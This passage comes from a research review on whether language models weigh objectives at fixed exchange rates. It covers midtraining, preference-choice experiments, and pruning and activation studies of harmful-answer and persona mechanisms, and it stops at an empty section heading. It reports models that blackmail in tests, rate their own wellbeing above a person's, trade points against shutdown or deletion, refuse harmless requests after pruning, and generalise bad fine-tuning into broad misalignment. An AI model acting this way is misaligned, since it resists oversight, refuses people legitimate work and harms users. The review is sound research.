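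The rewards explain these results better than the subject matter of the conversations does. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions, the model improved significantly on none of ten representative tests, compared with seven under the original rewards. This result complements the cheese experiment, in which the examples stayed the same and the explanation changed.

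More caution accounts for some of the improvement. The new model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. A heavier weight on harmlessness would have this effect. But when the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused, the new model still gave better answers on 19 of 20 tests. It also scored 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test. If training had only traded helpfulness for harmlessness, the new model should have become less helpful somewhere.

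The evidence also doesn't point to a single rule for good behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests and found an average correlation of only 0.107 between tests. One common factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation, whereas the figure was between 15.3% and 20.8% in 95% of random reshufflings of the scores. The models do seem to share some broad tendency, but the common factor leaves most of the variation unexplained. Training on several partly related traits could improve scores on many tests without merging those traits into one principle.

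The researchers also tried to undo the training by prompting the models to act as a careless medical adviser. The baseline's average score on five health and mental-health tests fell by 0.251, while the new model's fell by 0.119. Prompting them to act as a careful adviser affected both models about equally, so the new model hadn't simply learned to ignore instructions.

Next, they fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, a standard way to cause emergent misalignment. Its score fell by an average of 0.26 on two health tests, compared with 0.33 for a comparison model. On three broader alignment tests, it fell by only 0.10, compared with 0.36. The model therefore learned much of the bad medical advice but generalized it much less broadly than the comparison model did. Its earlier training may have made a broadly harmful solution harder to reach, which would change the usual advantage of general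 solutions over narrow ones.

But the comparison model had not been through this stage of reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any large amount of reinforcement learning might make good behaviour more persistent, whether or not it rewards these traits. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) notes that research on midtraining has also produced mixed results on persistence.

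### Stating a principle and acting on it

Training on documents can teach a model to describe a principle without teaching it to follow it. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an informal attempt to apply midtraining on synthetic documents to Gemini 3 Flash. The team's early models could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. After the team improved its documents, midtraining helped on most of four safety tests, which included agentic tasks and long conversations with a hostile partner. Fine-tuning on chats in which the model displayed the traits helped on all four.

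Anthropic found a closer link between knowledge and behaviour. Its experimental models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. But the models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what "you" believe. The models had learned facts about a character called Claude without fully identifying with it, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

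The choice of test can hide this problem. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents that linked compassion for animals with good results in many fields. The model scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers. The documents deliberately repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" and "sentient beings", and a version of the model that wrote the documents also graded the test. Some of the improvement could come from using vocabulary that the grader rewarded. The document-trained model was also trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens, compared with 0.19 million for the question-and-answer model. Its advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

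Tests of blackmail or leaked data are less vulnerable to this objection because they measure what a model does. But the large developers ran these tests on their own models, often with private test sets. OpenAI reduced the risk that its model would recognize a test by including 16 tests built from real user traffic. The new model did better on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points. Li and colleagues used open models, which makes their work easier for outsiders to check.

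A model can also learn the wrong general rule from its examples. Google DeepMind's team tried to teach Gemini when to ask for clarification, using examples in which the user's request was unclear. The model began asking for clarification all the time, even when a user asked what 1 + 1 is. According to the team, too many examples of "if X, then Y" teach a model to always do Y. Compression could explain this, as it could explain the spread of harmful medical advice to other subjects. In its most successful document, the team made the tradeoff part of the principle by also explaining how to trade the traits off against each other and when not to apply them.

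In most of these experiments, the developers wrote down the intended principle before training. Li and colleagues supplied it in documents, and Anthropic supplied it in both documents and answers rewritten to match its constitution. Their results show that models can take a principle from text and apply it to new cases, but they are weaker evidence that a model would infer the same principle from thousands of preference pairs that never mention it. OpenAI's experiment with health conversations comes closer to testing that, because its model learned from rewards without reading a document about its values. But those rewards followed written criteria for each trait, so the scores already reflected the judgements the model had to learn.

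## Choice experiments: whether exchange rates hold across situations

If a model weighs its objectives at a constant rate, that rate should be the same across situations. Researchers estimate such rates by having a model choose between many pairs of outcomes, much as economists infer what people value from what they buy. The outcomes in the main experiments involve lives, money, manners or the model's own shutdown, not helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiments therefore test whether language models have stable exchange rates at all, which is a precondition for the fixed-tradeoff account.

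### From choices to an exchange rate

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Each model answered each question 20 times, and the two options were swapped for half of those because models can favour whichever option comes first.

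A model's answers to the same question often vary. The researchers therefore treated the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve, following a model of choice that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and the chance of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. The fitting procedure adjusts the averages and deviations until the predicted chances match the observed ones as closely as possible. To find an exchange rate, the researchers ask about different quantities N of each good and fit the curve utility = a × ln N + b.

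Suppose, with invented numbers, that saving one life in country A has an average utility of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and saving one in country B has an average of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root in the formula is then 1, so the model picks A with probability Φ(0.7), or 76%. If a is 0.5 for both countries, M lives in B are worth one life in A when 0.3 + 0.5 × ln M = 1.0, which gives M = e^1.4, or about four lives.

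Small changes in a model's choices can change this rate a lot. A model with a utility gap of 0.6 would pick A 73% of the time, and its rate would be 3.3 to one. A model with a gap of 0.8 would differ in about one answer in 20, picking A 79% of the time, but its rate would be 5 to one.

### Coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes. They first checked whether the choices were coherent enough for a utility function to exist. One requirement is that, given any two outcomes, a model prefers one or is indifferent between them. Another is that its preferences are transitive, so a model that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Larger models were more decisive and had fewer cycles. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

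They then used the fitted utilities to predict choices for pairs left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o, the predictions were right 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Across models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

More capable models also came closer to maximising expected utility. The utility they assigned to a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

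Some exchange rates were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Developers presumably didn't intend either preference, and Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

The researchers also found that the utilities of different developers' models become more alike as the models get more capable, and they suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. If so, these exchange rates have little to do with how each developer balanced its objectives. But developers also train their assistants in similar ways after pretraining, which could cause some of the convergence. Later training can change the utilities. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly,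 it agreed with the assembly on 90.6% of test questions, up from 73.2%.

A model can have coherent preferences without giving its objectives fixed weights. Suppose a model always picks the option that saves more lives and looks at money only to break ties. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and a fitted utility function could predict its choices among any finite list of outcomes. Yet no amount of money would make up for one life, so the model has no exchange rate between them. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method, since a utility function can represent an absolute prohibition only by using infinite values. High predictive accuracy is therefore equally consistent with a strict general rule and a steady tradeoff.

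### The same choices in five contexts

Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results didn't depend on incidental features of the prompt. The utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions into other languages, changed the wording or the labels, or put the questions after a long, unrelated programming task. But in every version, the model was answering a bare question about its preferences.

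In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) told models they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and had to choose between two outcomes as part of the task. A fifth, neutral context had no such task. The 50 outcomes included deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved, AI systems gaining power and attempts to shut the model down. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs 20 times in each of the five contexts, or 122,500 choices per model. Unlike in the earlier study, the models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

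The ranking of outcomes changed little across contexts. The average rank correlation between pairs of contexts was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But with 50 outcomes, that correlation allows a typical outcome to move about four places. On average, 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and calculated the exchange rate between two outcomes by dividing the utility of one by that of the other. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the largest exchange rate across the five contexts by the smallest. A result of 2 means that the rate doubled from one context to another.

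| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Shift in exchange rate, median pair | Shift exceeded by 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 1.69× | 20.75× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60% | 2.15× | 5.40× |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 2.33× | 21.64× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49× | 36.73× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68× | 25.41× |
| Average | 60.8% | 2.47× | 22.07× |

In comparisons of lives with large sums of money, the median shift was 1.89×. In some cases the ranking also changed. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of the seven regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other three contexts.

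The smallest model's exchange rates varied least across situations, and Claude's varied most. If models learn fixed tradeoffs, a more capable model should apply the same rate to better estimates, so it shouldn't become more sensitive to context. But the comparison covers only five models from four developers, and the models differ in much more than capability.

The exchange-rate figures probably overstate the instability. A ratio becomes very large when the outcome in the denominator has a utility near zero. If receiving $1 has a utility of 0.05 in one context and 0.10 in another, every ratio to it halves, even though its utility is small in both. Near-zero denominators could account for many of the extreme values. Comparing the largest of five estimates with the smallest also exaggerates any sampling error. When Trhlik and colleagues instead averaged the shifts between pairs of contexts,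 the median fell from 2.47× to 1.55×.

Their ratio also measures something different from Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rate, so the two studies' figures can't be compared directly. In the two-country example, the ratio is 1.0 divided by 0.3, or about 3.3, while the exchange rate is about 4 lives in B for one in A.

The size of the shifts also depended on whether the models could reason before answering. When Qwen had to answer immediately, as in the earlier study, its median shift was only 1.36×, but its shift for money against lives was 1.79×, almost as large as with reasoning.

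### Whether noise explains the shifts

Trhlik and colleagues also compared the effect of context with ordinary noise, but only in a separate experiment where models chose which of two countries had, for example, better "vibes", a more interesting culture or a higher life expectancy. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context significantly changed the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons. Rewording the instructions significantly changed them in three of 30, and changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, did so in eight of 150.

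The shifts also went in the same direction in all five models, which wouldn't happen if they were random errors. Relative to its own average, each model ranked Global South countries higher when writing a video script and Global North countries higher in the neutral version.

A general increase in noise can't easily explain the changing exchange rates either. Thurstone's formula predicts the same choices when every average and standard deviation is multiplied by the same number, so a context that made all of a model's judgements equally noisier would shrink the fitted utilities together relative to the noise and leave their ratios unchanged. Noise could still have inflated the measured shifts by making utilities near zero hard to estimate. How much of the 2.47× is due to this is unknown without a paraphrase test of the exchange rates themselves.

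Noise better explains some of the incoherence in another study. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, put eight models in a game where they chose 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. The prompt told them to maximise their points, but also that choosing 3 would bring a penalty. In five versions of the game, the penalty was less computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. Each penalty or reward had an intensity from 0 to 10, and each model played 50 times at every level. A model that weighs points against deletion should choose 3 less often as the threat of deletion grows.

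The researchers sorted the 48 combinations of model and penalty or reward as follows:

| Behaviour as intensity rises | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large, smooth change | 1 | 2.1% |
| Clear change, usually at a threshold | 4 | 8.3% |
| Weak or irregular change | 17 | 35.4% |
| No tradeoff detected | 26 | 54.2% |

They counted the first two rows, 10.4% of the combinations, as meaningfully coherent. (The paper's introduction gives 8.3%, the share for the second row alone.) GPT-4o, whose choices Mazeika and colleagues predicted well, reached the second row for only one penalty, the loss of computing power.

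The standard for coherence was very strict, so this may not be the direct contradiction it appears to be. To reach either of the top two rows, a model's choices had to move in the same direction at each of the ten steps in intensity. If a model's true chance of choosing 3 is 80% at two neighbouring levels, then in samples of 50 it will appear to choose 3 more often at the second level about 45% of the time, and a single apparent reversal disqualifies it. GPT-4o's rate of choosing 3 varied by 90 percentage points as the restrictions on its capabilities grew, with a very large average difference between low and high intensities. Mikaelson and colleagues still classed this as weak because the change was irregular. Under Thurstone's model, small reversals of this kind would have counted as noise.

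The bottom row doesn't necessarily show incoherence either. Claude Opus 4.1 always chose 3, at every intensity of shutdown. A model would do this if it cared only about points, followed the rule "do what the prompt asks", or had a fixed weighting that put enough weight on points. But Opus 4.1 switched abruptly when the penalty was deletion, which is harder to explain with a single weight on survival, unless it considered shutdown harmless.

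### Separating preferences from poor decisions

A model can also misjudge the consequences of its choices, which looks like a change in its values. Suppose a model shares a fishery with others. Taking extra fish now adds 2 to its utility, but the damage to the stock lowers its utility by 3 in the next round. A model that gives both rounds full weight gets 2 − 3 = −1 and doesn't take the extra fish. One that gives the next round half as much weight gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and takes them. Both models may care equally about the other fishers, but a researcher who assumed perfect planning would conclude that the second was more selfish.

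Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these causes. Their method estimates how much a model values its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. It separately estimates how the model departs from perfect decisions, including how far ahead it plans, how much it discounts the future, how often it repeats its last action and how often it chooses at random.

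The models played three games in which individual and common interests conflict. In one, players contribute to a public good, in another they must together avert a risky loss, and in the third they draw on a shared resource. The researchers used instructions to assign the models 24 sets of priorities. They also gave the models 15 standard economics tests that each measure one preference.

Preferences estimated from the standard tests didn't consistently predict what the models did in the games. Estimates from one game had some predictive value in the others, and allowing for imperfect decisions improved predictions of new choices. Abels and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for weights that carry over, because they estimated them in one setting and used them to predict behaviour in another. But the instructions in every game specified what each model should prioritise, so consistent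 behaviour may come from following the same instructions rather than from weights acquired in training. The fitted models also include habits, such as repeating an action, that could carry over between games.

Their findings help explain why studies of preference reach different results. A single-answer question needs no planning, so it may give consistent results that fail to predict choices in a longer task. Imperfect planning is less likely to explain the shifts between a school essay and a Reddit post, because both have the same fully described outcomes and involve no later moves.

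### Truth against kindness

Informativeness and kindness are closer to an assistant's objectives than fish or shutdown. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured the tradeoff between them with a model psychologists developed to explain polite speech in people. In a typical case, someone has baked a cake, and an expert who privately gives it one star out of five must choose what to say. The eight options are four descriptions and their negations, such as "amazing" and "not amazing".

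The model scores each possible remark by

ω_inf × information + ω_soc × kindness + ω_pre × presentation.

Information is the logarithm of the probability that a listener would infer the true rating. Kindness is the rating the listener would expect on average. Presentation measures how well the remark conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to show. The speaker usually picks remarks with high scores but sometimes picks others.

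This example again uses invented numbers and leaves out presentation for simplicity. After hearing "terrible", the listener thinks one star is 80% likely and expects 1.2 stars. After hearing "not amazing", the listener thinks one star is 30% likely and expects 2.2 stars. With weights of 0.6 on information and 0.4 on kindness, "terrible" scores 0.35 and "not amazing" scores 0.16, so the speaker prefers "terrible". If the weights are reversed, the scores are 0.63 and 0.84, and the speaker prefers "not amazing". Working backwards from many such choices gives an estimate of the weights.

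Murthy and colleagues found that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave more weight to information and less to kindness when they reasoned first. Instructions to be informative or to make someone feel good moved the models' weights in the expected direction, and more than the same goals moved people's weights. On choices not used to fit them, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. The fitted weights were clearly better, although the random weights were not far off.

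The researchers then tracked how the weights changed during training. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, on one of two feedback datasets with one of two methods, making eight combinations. One dataset was Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The other, UltraFeedback, rewards truthfulness, honesty and following instructions, so the researchers expected it to put more weight on information.

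The weights changed most in the first quarter of this training. Under the simplest fixed-tradeoff account, feedback that rewards different things should leave different weights. But the final balance seemed to depend more on the starting model and its pretraining data than on the feedback dataset or the training method. This agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' suspicion that much of what looks like a model's values comes from pretraining.

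However, the experiment may understate the effect of feedback. Both starting models had already been through their developers' assistant training, so a difference between them may not come from pretraining. The reinforcement learning runs also all took their scores from the same existing reward model, whichever dataset supplied the prompts, so they differed less in what they rewarded than the dataset names suggest.

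### When a changing rate follows a rule

An exchange rate can change from case to case even when a simple rule determines every choice. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. If each extra month reduced the money's value by the same percentage, the rate between money and waiting would be constant. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve much better, as people's often do. A hyperbolic curve divides the value of money received after t months by 1 + kt. With an illustrative k of 0.1, the first month of waiting reduces the value by 9%, but the sixtieth reduces the remaining value by only 1.4%.

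The shifts that Trhlik and colleagues found could also follow a single rule, such as writing what suits the occasion. A model following that rule would argue differently in a school essay than on Reddit, without any change in what it would do if lives were really at stake. The researchers say they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. They suggest that contexts may activate different systems of judgement that the model acquired from different kinds of text. That would be closer to a patchwork than to a single rule, and would resemble shard theory's idea that particular contexts activate particular values.

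A model with fixed weights could still choose differently across contexts if context changed its estimates, as with the fireworks question. This explanation is weaker when the outcome stays the same. Preventing one death in Europe is the same benefit in a news article and a school essay, so a constant exchange rate should give it the same value relative to $1 million. Context could still matter if it changed the model's background assumptions. Mazeika and colleagues point out that models can assume their own starting state of the world, and that a model that assumes cancer has already been cured might assign little value to a cure.

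Stable exchange rates would be just as ambiguous. A model that values lives equally in every country has a constant one-to-one exchange rate. It could have learned the rule that all lives count equally, or separate weights for each country that happen to match. Its choices would be the same in either case, except possibly for a country or group missing from its training.

A trained model's choices also reflect the preferences it had before training on the weighted objective. Murthy and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring the same model repeatedly during training. The other studies measure only the finished model, so an exchange rate such as ten American lives to one Japanese life can't be traced to a particular stage of training.

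## Evidence from inside the network: shared or separate mechanisms

Researchers can't always tell from a model's choices whether it follows one rule or has separate weights that happen to match, but they can look for the difference inside the network. If one mechanism handles every kind of harm, damaging it should change the model's behavior on all of them. If each kind has its own mechanism, damaging one should leave the others working.

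### Directions, removal and pruning

A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, at every layer for each token it processes. In Qwen2.5-14B, each list has 5,120 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. To find a *direction* for harm, researchers average the activations for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. They then score a new request for harm by measuring how far its activations lie along that direction.

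Such a score can be accurate and still mean very little. In an exploratory post, Maruyama and Pace computed directions for seven kinds of harm at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B. Even close to the random starting point, the directions ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 90% of the time. When the researchers reworded the test requests to avoid shared vocabulary, the early scores fell to roughly 60% to 80%. The directions had been picking up particular words. (LessWrong's automated screening rejected the post, so its results need independent confirmation.)

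In an intervention, researchers change the network and measure how its behaviour changes. If h is an activation and d is a direction of length 1, they can remove the direction by replacing h with h − (h·d)d, or strengthen it by replacing h with h + αd, where α sets how much of d is added. For example, if h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), removal gives (0, 4). Researchers can also prune the network by setting chosen parameters to zero.

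If the behaviour changes, and the same operation on a random direction or random parameters does nothing, the chosen component must contribute to the behaviour. A correlation can't establish that. But the component may have other functions too, and other components may contribute to the same behaviour.

### Producing harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied how models write harmful answers once a jailbreak has got past their refusals. They ranked parameters by their estimated contribution to such answers, excluded those that mattered most for ordinary tasks, and pruned the highest-ranked of the rest by setting them to zero. In three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, they needed to prune only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in the smallest model.

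The researchers rated answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. With refusals disabled, pruning cut the average score by 82% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 95% and 91% in two Qwen models, while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by at most five percentage points. Those tests used requests from the same collection the researchers had used to identify which parameters to prune. On a different collection, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Pruning settings may explain part of the difference between the two collections, because the percentages above come from the best setting within the five-point accuracy limit.

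To test whether different harms share parameters, the researchers used requests for one kind of harm to identify which parameters to prune, then tested the pruned model on another kind. They excluded requests that involved both. Pruning parameters found with malware requests also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Nearly every other pairing gave a similar result. The parameters for different harms overlapped considerably, but hardly at all with those for trivia.

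Pruning random parameters of similar size had almost no effect. However, the method does not separate every ability so cleanly. When the researchers tried to prune factual knowledge, the model lost its capacity for harmful answers roughly in proportion to the knowledge it lost.

These results are hard to explain if a model has unrelated habits for malware and hate speech. But the common factor may be that developers trained the model to refuse both. After pruning, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. The Qwen models usually answered, but the 14-billion-parameter model apologised first in 73% of cases. Developers train models to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, and ordinary financial advice apparently depends on some of the same parameters.

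Maruyama and Pace also found that the sharing was only partial. In Olmo, the directions for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime and drugs stayed close together, while the privacy direction remained apart throughout training. All seven directions had a common component but never merged into one.

### The stage at which the separation appears

Orgad and colleagues repeated the pruning on successive versions of OLMo-3-7B. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness they could achieve without lowering trivia accuracy by more than ten percentage points. They disabled refusals only in the versions that had been through assistant training.

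| Stage of training | Refusals left in place | Refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 47% | – |
| Midtraining | 55% | – |
| Training on long texts | 78% | – |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 82% | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Before DPO, pruning worked largely by making the model refuse more often. After DPO, the researchers could use pruning to damage the model's ability to write harmful answers even when it couldn't refuse.

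Other models support the link with safety training. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, showed a reduction of only 40% with refusals disabled. Qwen models showed a clear separation even before assistant training, but they already refused many requests at that stage, so their pretraining data probably included examples of refusal. The separation was clearer in larger models, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters showed none.

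Orgad and colleagues call this change "mechanistic compression", meaning that the ability comes to depend on fewer and more separable parameters. They didn't measure description length, so the result doesn't show that the model found a shorter rule. They also didn't control OLMo's training, and they acknowledge that something other than DPO itself might have caused the change. Still, the timing is suggestive, because developers balance helpfulness against harmlessness mainly in the preference stage.

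### Helpfulness, judgement and refusal

A mechanism for producing harmful answers can be separate from the one for recalling trivia and still overlap with the one for helpfulness, since writing malware on request is one way of doing what a user asks. Of the ordinary abilities that Orgad and colleagues tested, pruning did the most damage to instruction following, partly because the models began refusing too readily. So some of the pruned parameters must normally help the model comply. Orgad and colleagues also cite Ponkshe and colleagues (2026), who looked for a cleanly separable safety component among the parameters and didn't find one. Helpfulness and safety seem to use partly overlapping components.

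There is better evidence that models use separate mechanisms to judge harm and to produce it. The next table shows how pruning the parameters used to produce harmful answers affected related abilities. The pruned models often refused even to classify a request, so the researchers started the response for them with either a neutral opening or the first few words of an expected answer.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B: before | After | Qwen2.5-14B: before | After |
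|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests flagged as harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests flagged as harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

Both models could still explain why a request was harmful and recognise most harmful requests. But Llama clearly got worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and flagged nearly a third of the harmless ones as harmful. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples restored much of the ability to write harmful answers, so the pruning hadn't erased the underlying knowledge.

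Refusing seems to be partly separate from judging harm. Zhao and colleagues (2025), cited by both Orgad and colleagues and Maruyama and Pace, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal as different directions. In the pruning experiments, damage to five to seven neighbouring layers removed refusals as effectively as damage throughout the network. No similarly small group of layers accounted for harmful answers. However, removing refusals also impaired judgement of harm. One method cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-14B recognised from 99% to 63%, and a more aggressive method cut it to 18%.

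This arrangement is consistent with a model that first estimates harm and then uses that estimate to choose a response. The model could choose by applying a rule such as "refuse anything seriously harmful" or by weighing the estimated harm against the usefulness of an answer.

### A subspace for reckless characters

Emergent misalignment appears to involve a different mechanism. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the parameters for harmful answers and then fine-tuned models on bad advice, misalignment fell in some cases but not consistently. When they instead pruned parameters identified from the answers of misaligned models before fine-tuning, misalignment fell in every model and subject they tested, and usually also when the fine-tuning covered a different subject. The models still learned the bad advice. Another version of the study, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using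 a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, attributes emergent misalignment to the compression of harm-related parameters, but the inconsistent results of pruning the parameters for harmful answers make that explanation doubtful.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looks for the broad lesson in activations. The researcher gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same responses to read after two introductions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the responses were identical, any difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. The four strongest directions of difference in each subject formed a *subspace*, the set of all combinations of those directions.

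The character subspaces for four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical. Random subspaces would overlap by 0.0008. A similar comparison for style, using formal and casual writing, gave more overlap between subjects, at 0.80, so sharing across subjects isn't unique to character. But about 82% of the shared character subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

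The researcher then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its activations at every step. This cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%. When the researcher instead added the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, misalignment rose with the strength of the addition, from 0% to 45.4%. Adding a random direction at the same strength had no such effect.

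This is strong evidence that something present before fine-tuning helped the lesson spread, but the intervention also kept the model from learning the lesson. Its score for learning the bad advice fell from 0.90 to zero. That score used the same alignment ratings as the main result, so any general improvement in alignment would have lowered it. Even so, the researcher can't tell whether the intervention blocked misalignment or the ability to act as any bad character. Orgad and colleagues' pruning is more informative on this point, because their models learned the narrow lesson but generalized it less.

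Removing the subspace from a model that had *already* learned to misbehave eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment, so other mechanisms also produce misaligned behaviour. All the measurements come from one model that had been through assistant training, so they don't show whether pretraining or later training created the subspace.

Another result complicates the idea that the model infers a malicious author from its examples. The first step of fine-tuning on insecure code pushed the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. But after 375 steps, the models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version.

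### Tracing features to web text

If the relevant characters exist before fine-tuning, they may come from stories and arguments in the pretraining text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for them with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many thousands of features that often correspond to recognisable themes. They compared which features were active in four open models after fine-tuning on harmful advice and after fine-tuning on good advice about the same subjects. Harmful advice strengthened features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features related to refusal and empathy.

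The researchers chose about 30 features per model and strengthened them one at a time. About a fifth of them caused misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature that normally responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil" made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment.

The features produced several different characters. In Gemma 2, one led to declarations about ruling the world, another to rigid moral views about gender, and a third to political mobilisation. The features that caused the most misalignment were also not always the best ones to suppress in a fine-tuned model. These results suggest several broad characters with a common interest in power and control, and make a single rule such as "be harmful" less likely.

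Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features that had caused misalignment. The top documents often concerned villains, domination and deliberately using power to do harm. The models' real pretraining data are secret, so the researchers used an open collection instead, which makes this only indirect evidence of where the features came from.

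Fine-tuning on the retrieved documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material did. This was true even for models other than the one used to find the documents. The theme of the training data therefore doesn't by itself determine what a model learns. A model may learn what villains are like by reading about them but need example answers to learn to respond as one. The phrasing of the generated text could also explain the result, because the two datasets differ in both format and phrasing.

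### Compression and content in reward models

Reward models allow a more precise look at the mechanism because each answer ends up as one number. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* also examines the activations of its two reward models, which had learned to prefer harmful answers in one field. The network turns the prompt and answer into a final activation h, and a fixed list of weights w, called the *head*, converts it into a score:

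score = w·h = |w| × |h| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. An angle below 90° gives a positive score, and an angle above 90° a negative one.

Before fine-tuning, sound answers in the Llama-based model were at an average angle of 77.9° to the head and harmful ones at 92.8°, so sound answers scored higher. Fine-tuning shrank the angle between a sound answer and a harmful answer to the same question from 27.6° to 3.5°. The researchers call this compression, but it isn't directly related to describing data in fewer bits.

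Sound and harmful answers also moved close together in a control model that learned to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, yet sound answers still scored higher in about 90% of pairs. Only the models trained on harmful preferences rotated the harmful answers past the sound ones, leaving them between 1.05° and 1.42° closer to the head. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning of any kind causes this compression, while the content of the data determines which answers score higher.

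The order of events supports this. By step 10 of 63, about 70% of the original difference in angle to the head had disappeared, but the models still preferred the harmful answer in only 3% to 8% of pairs. This compression left a gap so small that a slight rotation could reverse the preference. The researchers didn't test whether the reversal would have happened without the compression. But in the related language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO raised the preference for harmful answers from 25% to around 70% while the angle between the two groups grew from 19° to more than 50°.

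The politeness control wasn't perfectly neutral, because the politer answers also tended to be less specific. The reward models fine-tuned on the harmful lesson lost between 7 and 11 percentage points of accuracy on a standard safety test, but they still usually preferred the safer answer.

### General concepts with fixed weights

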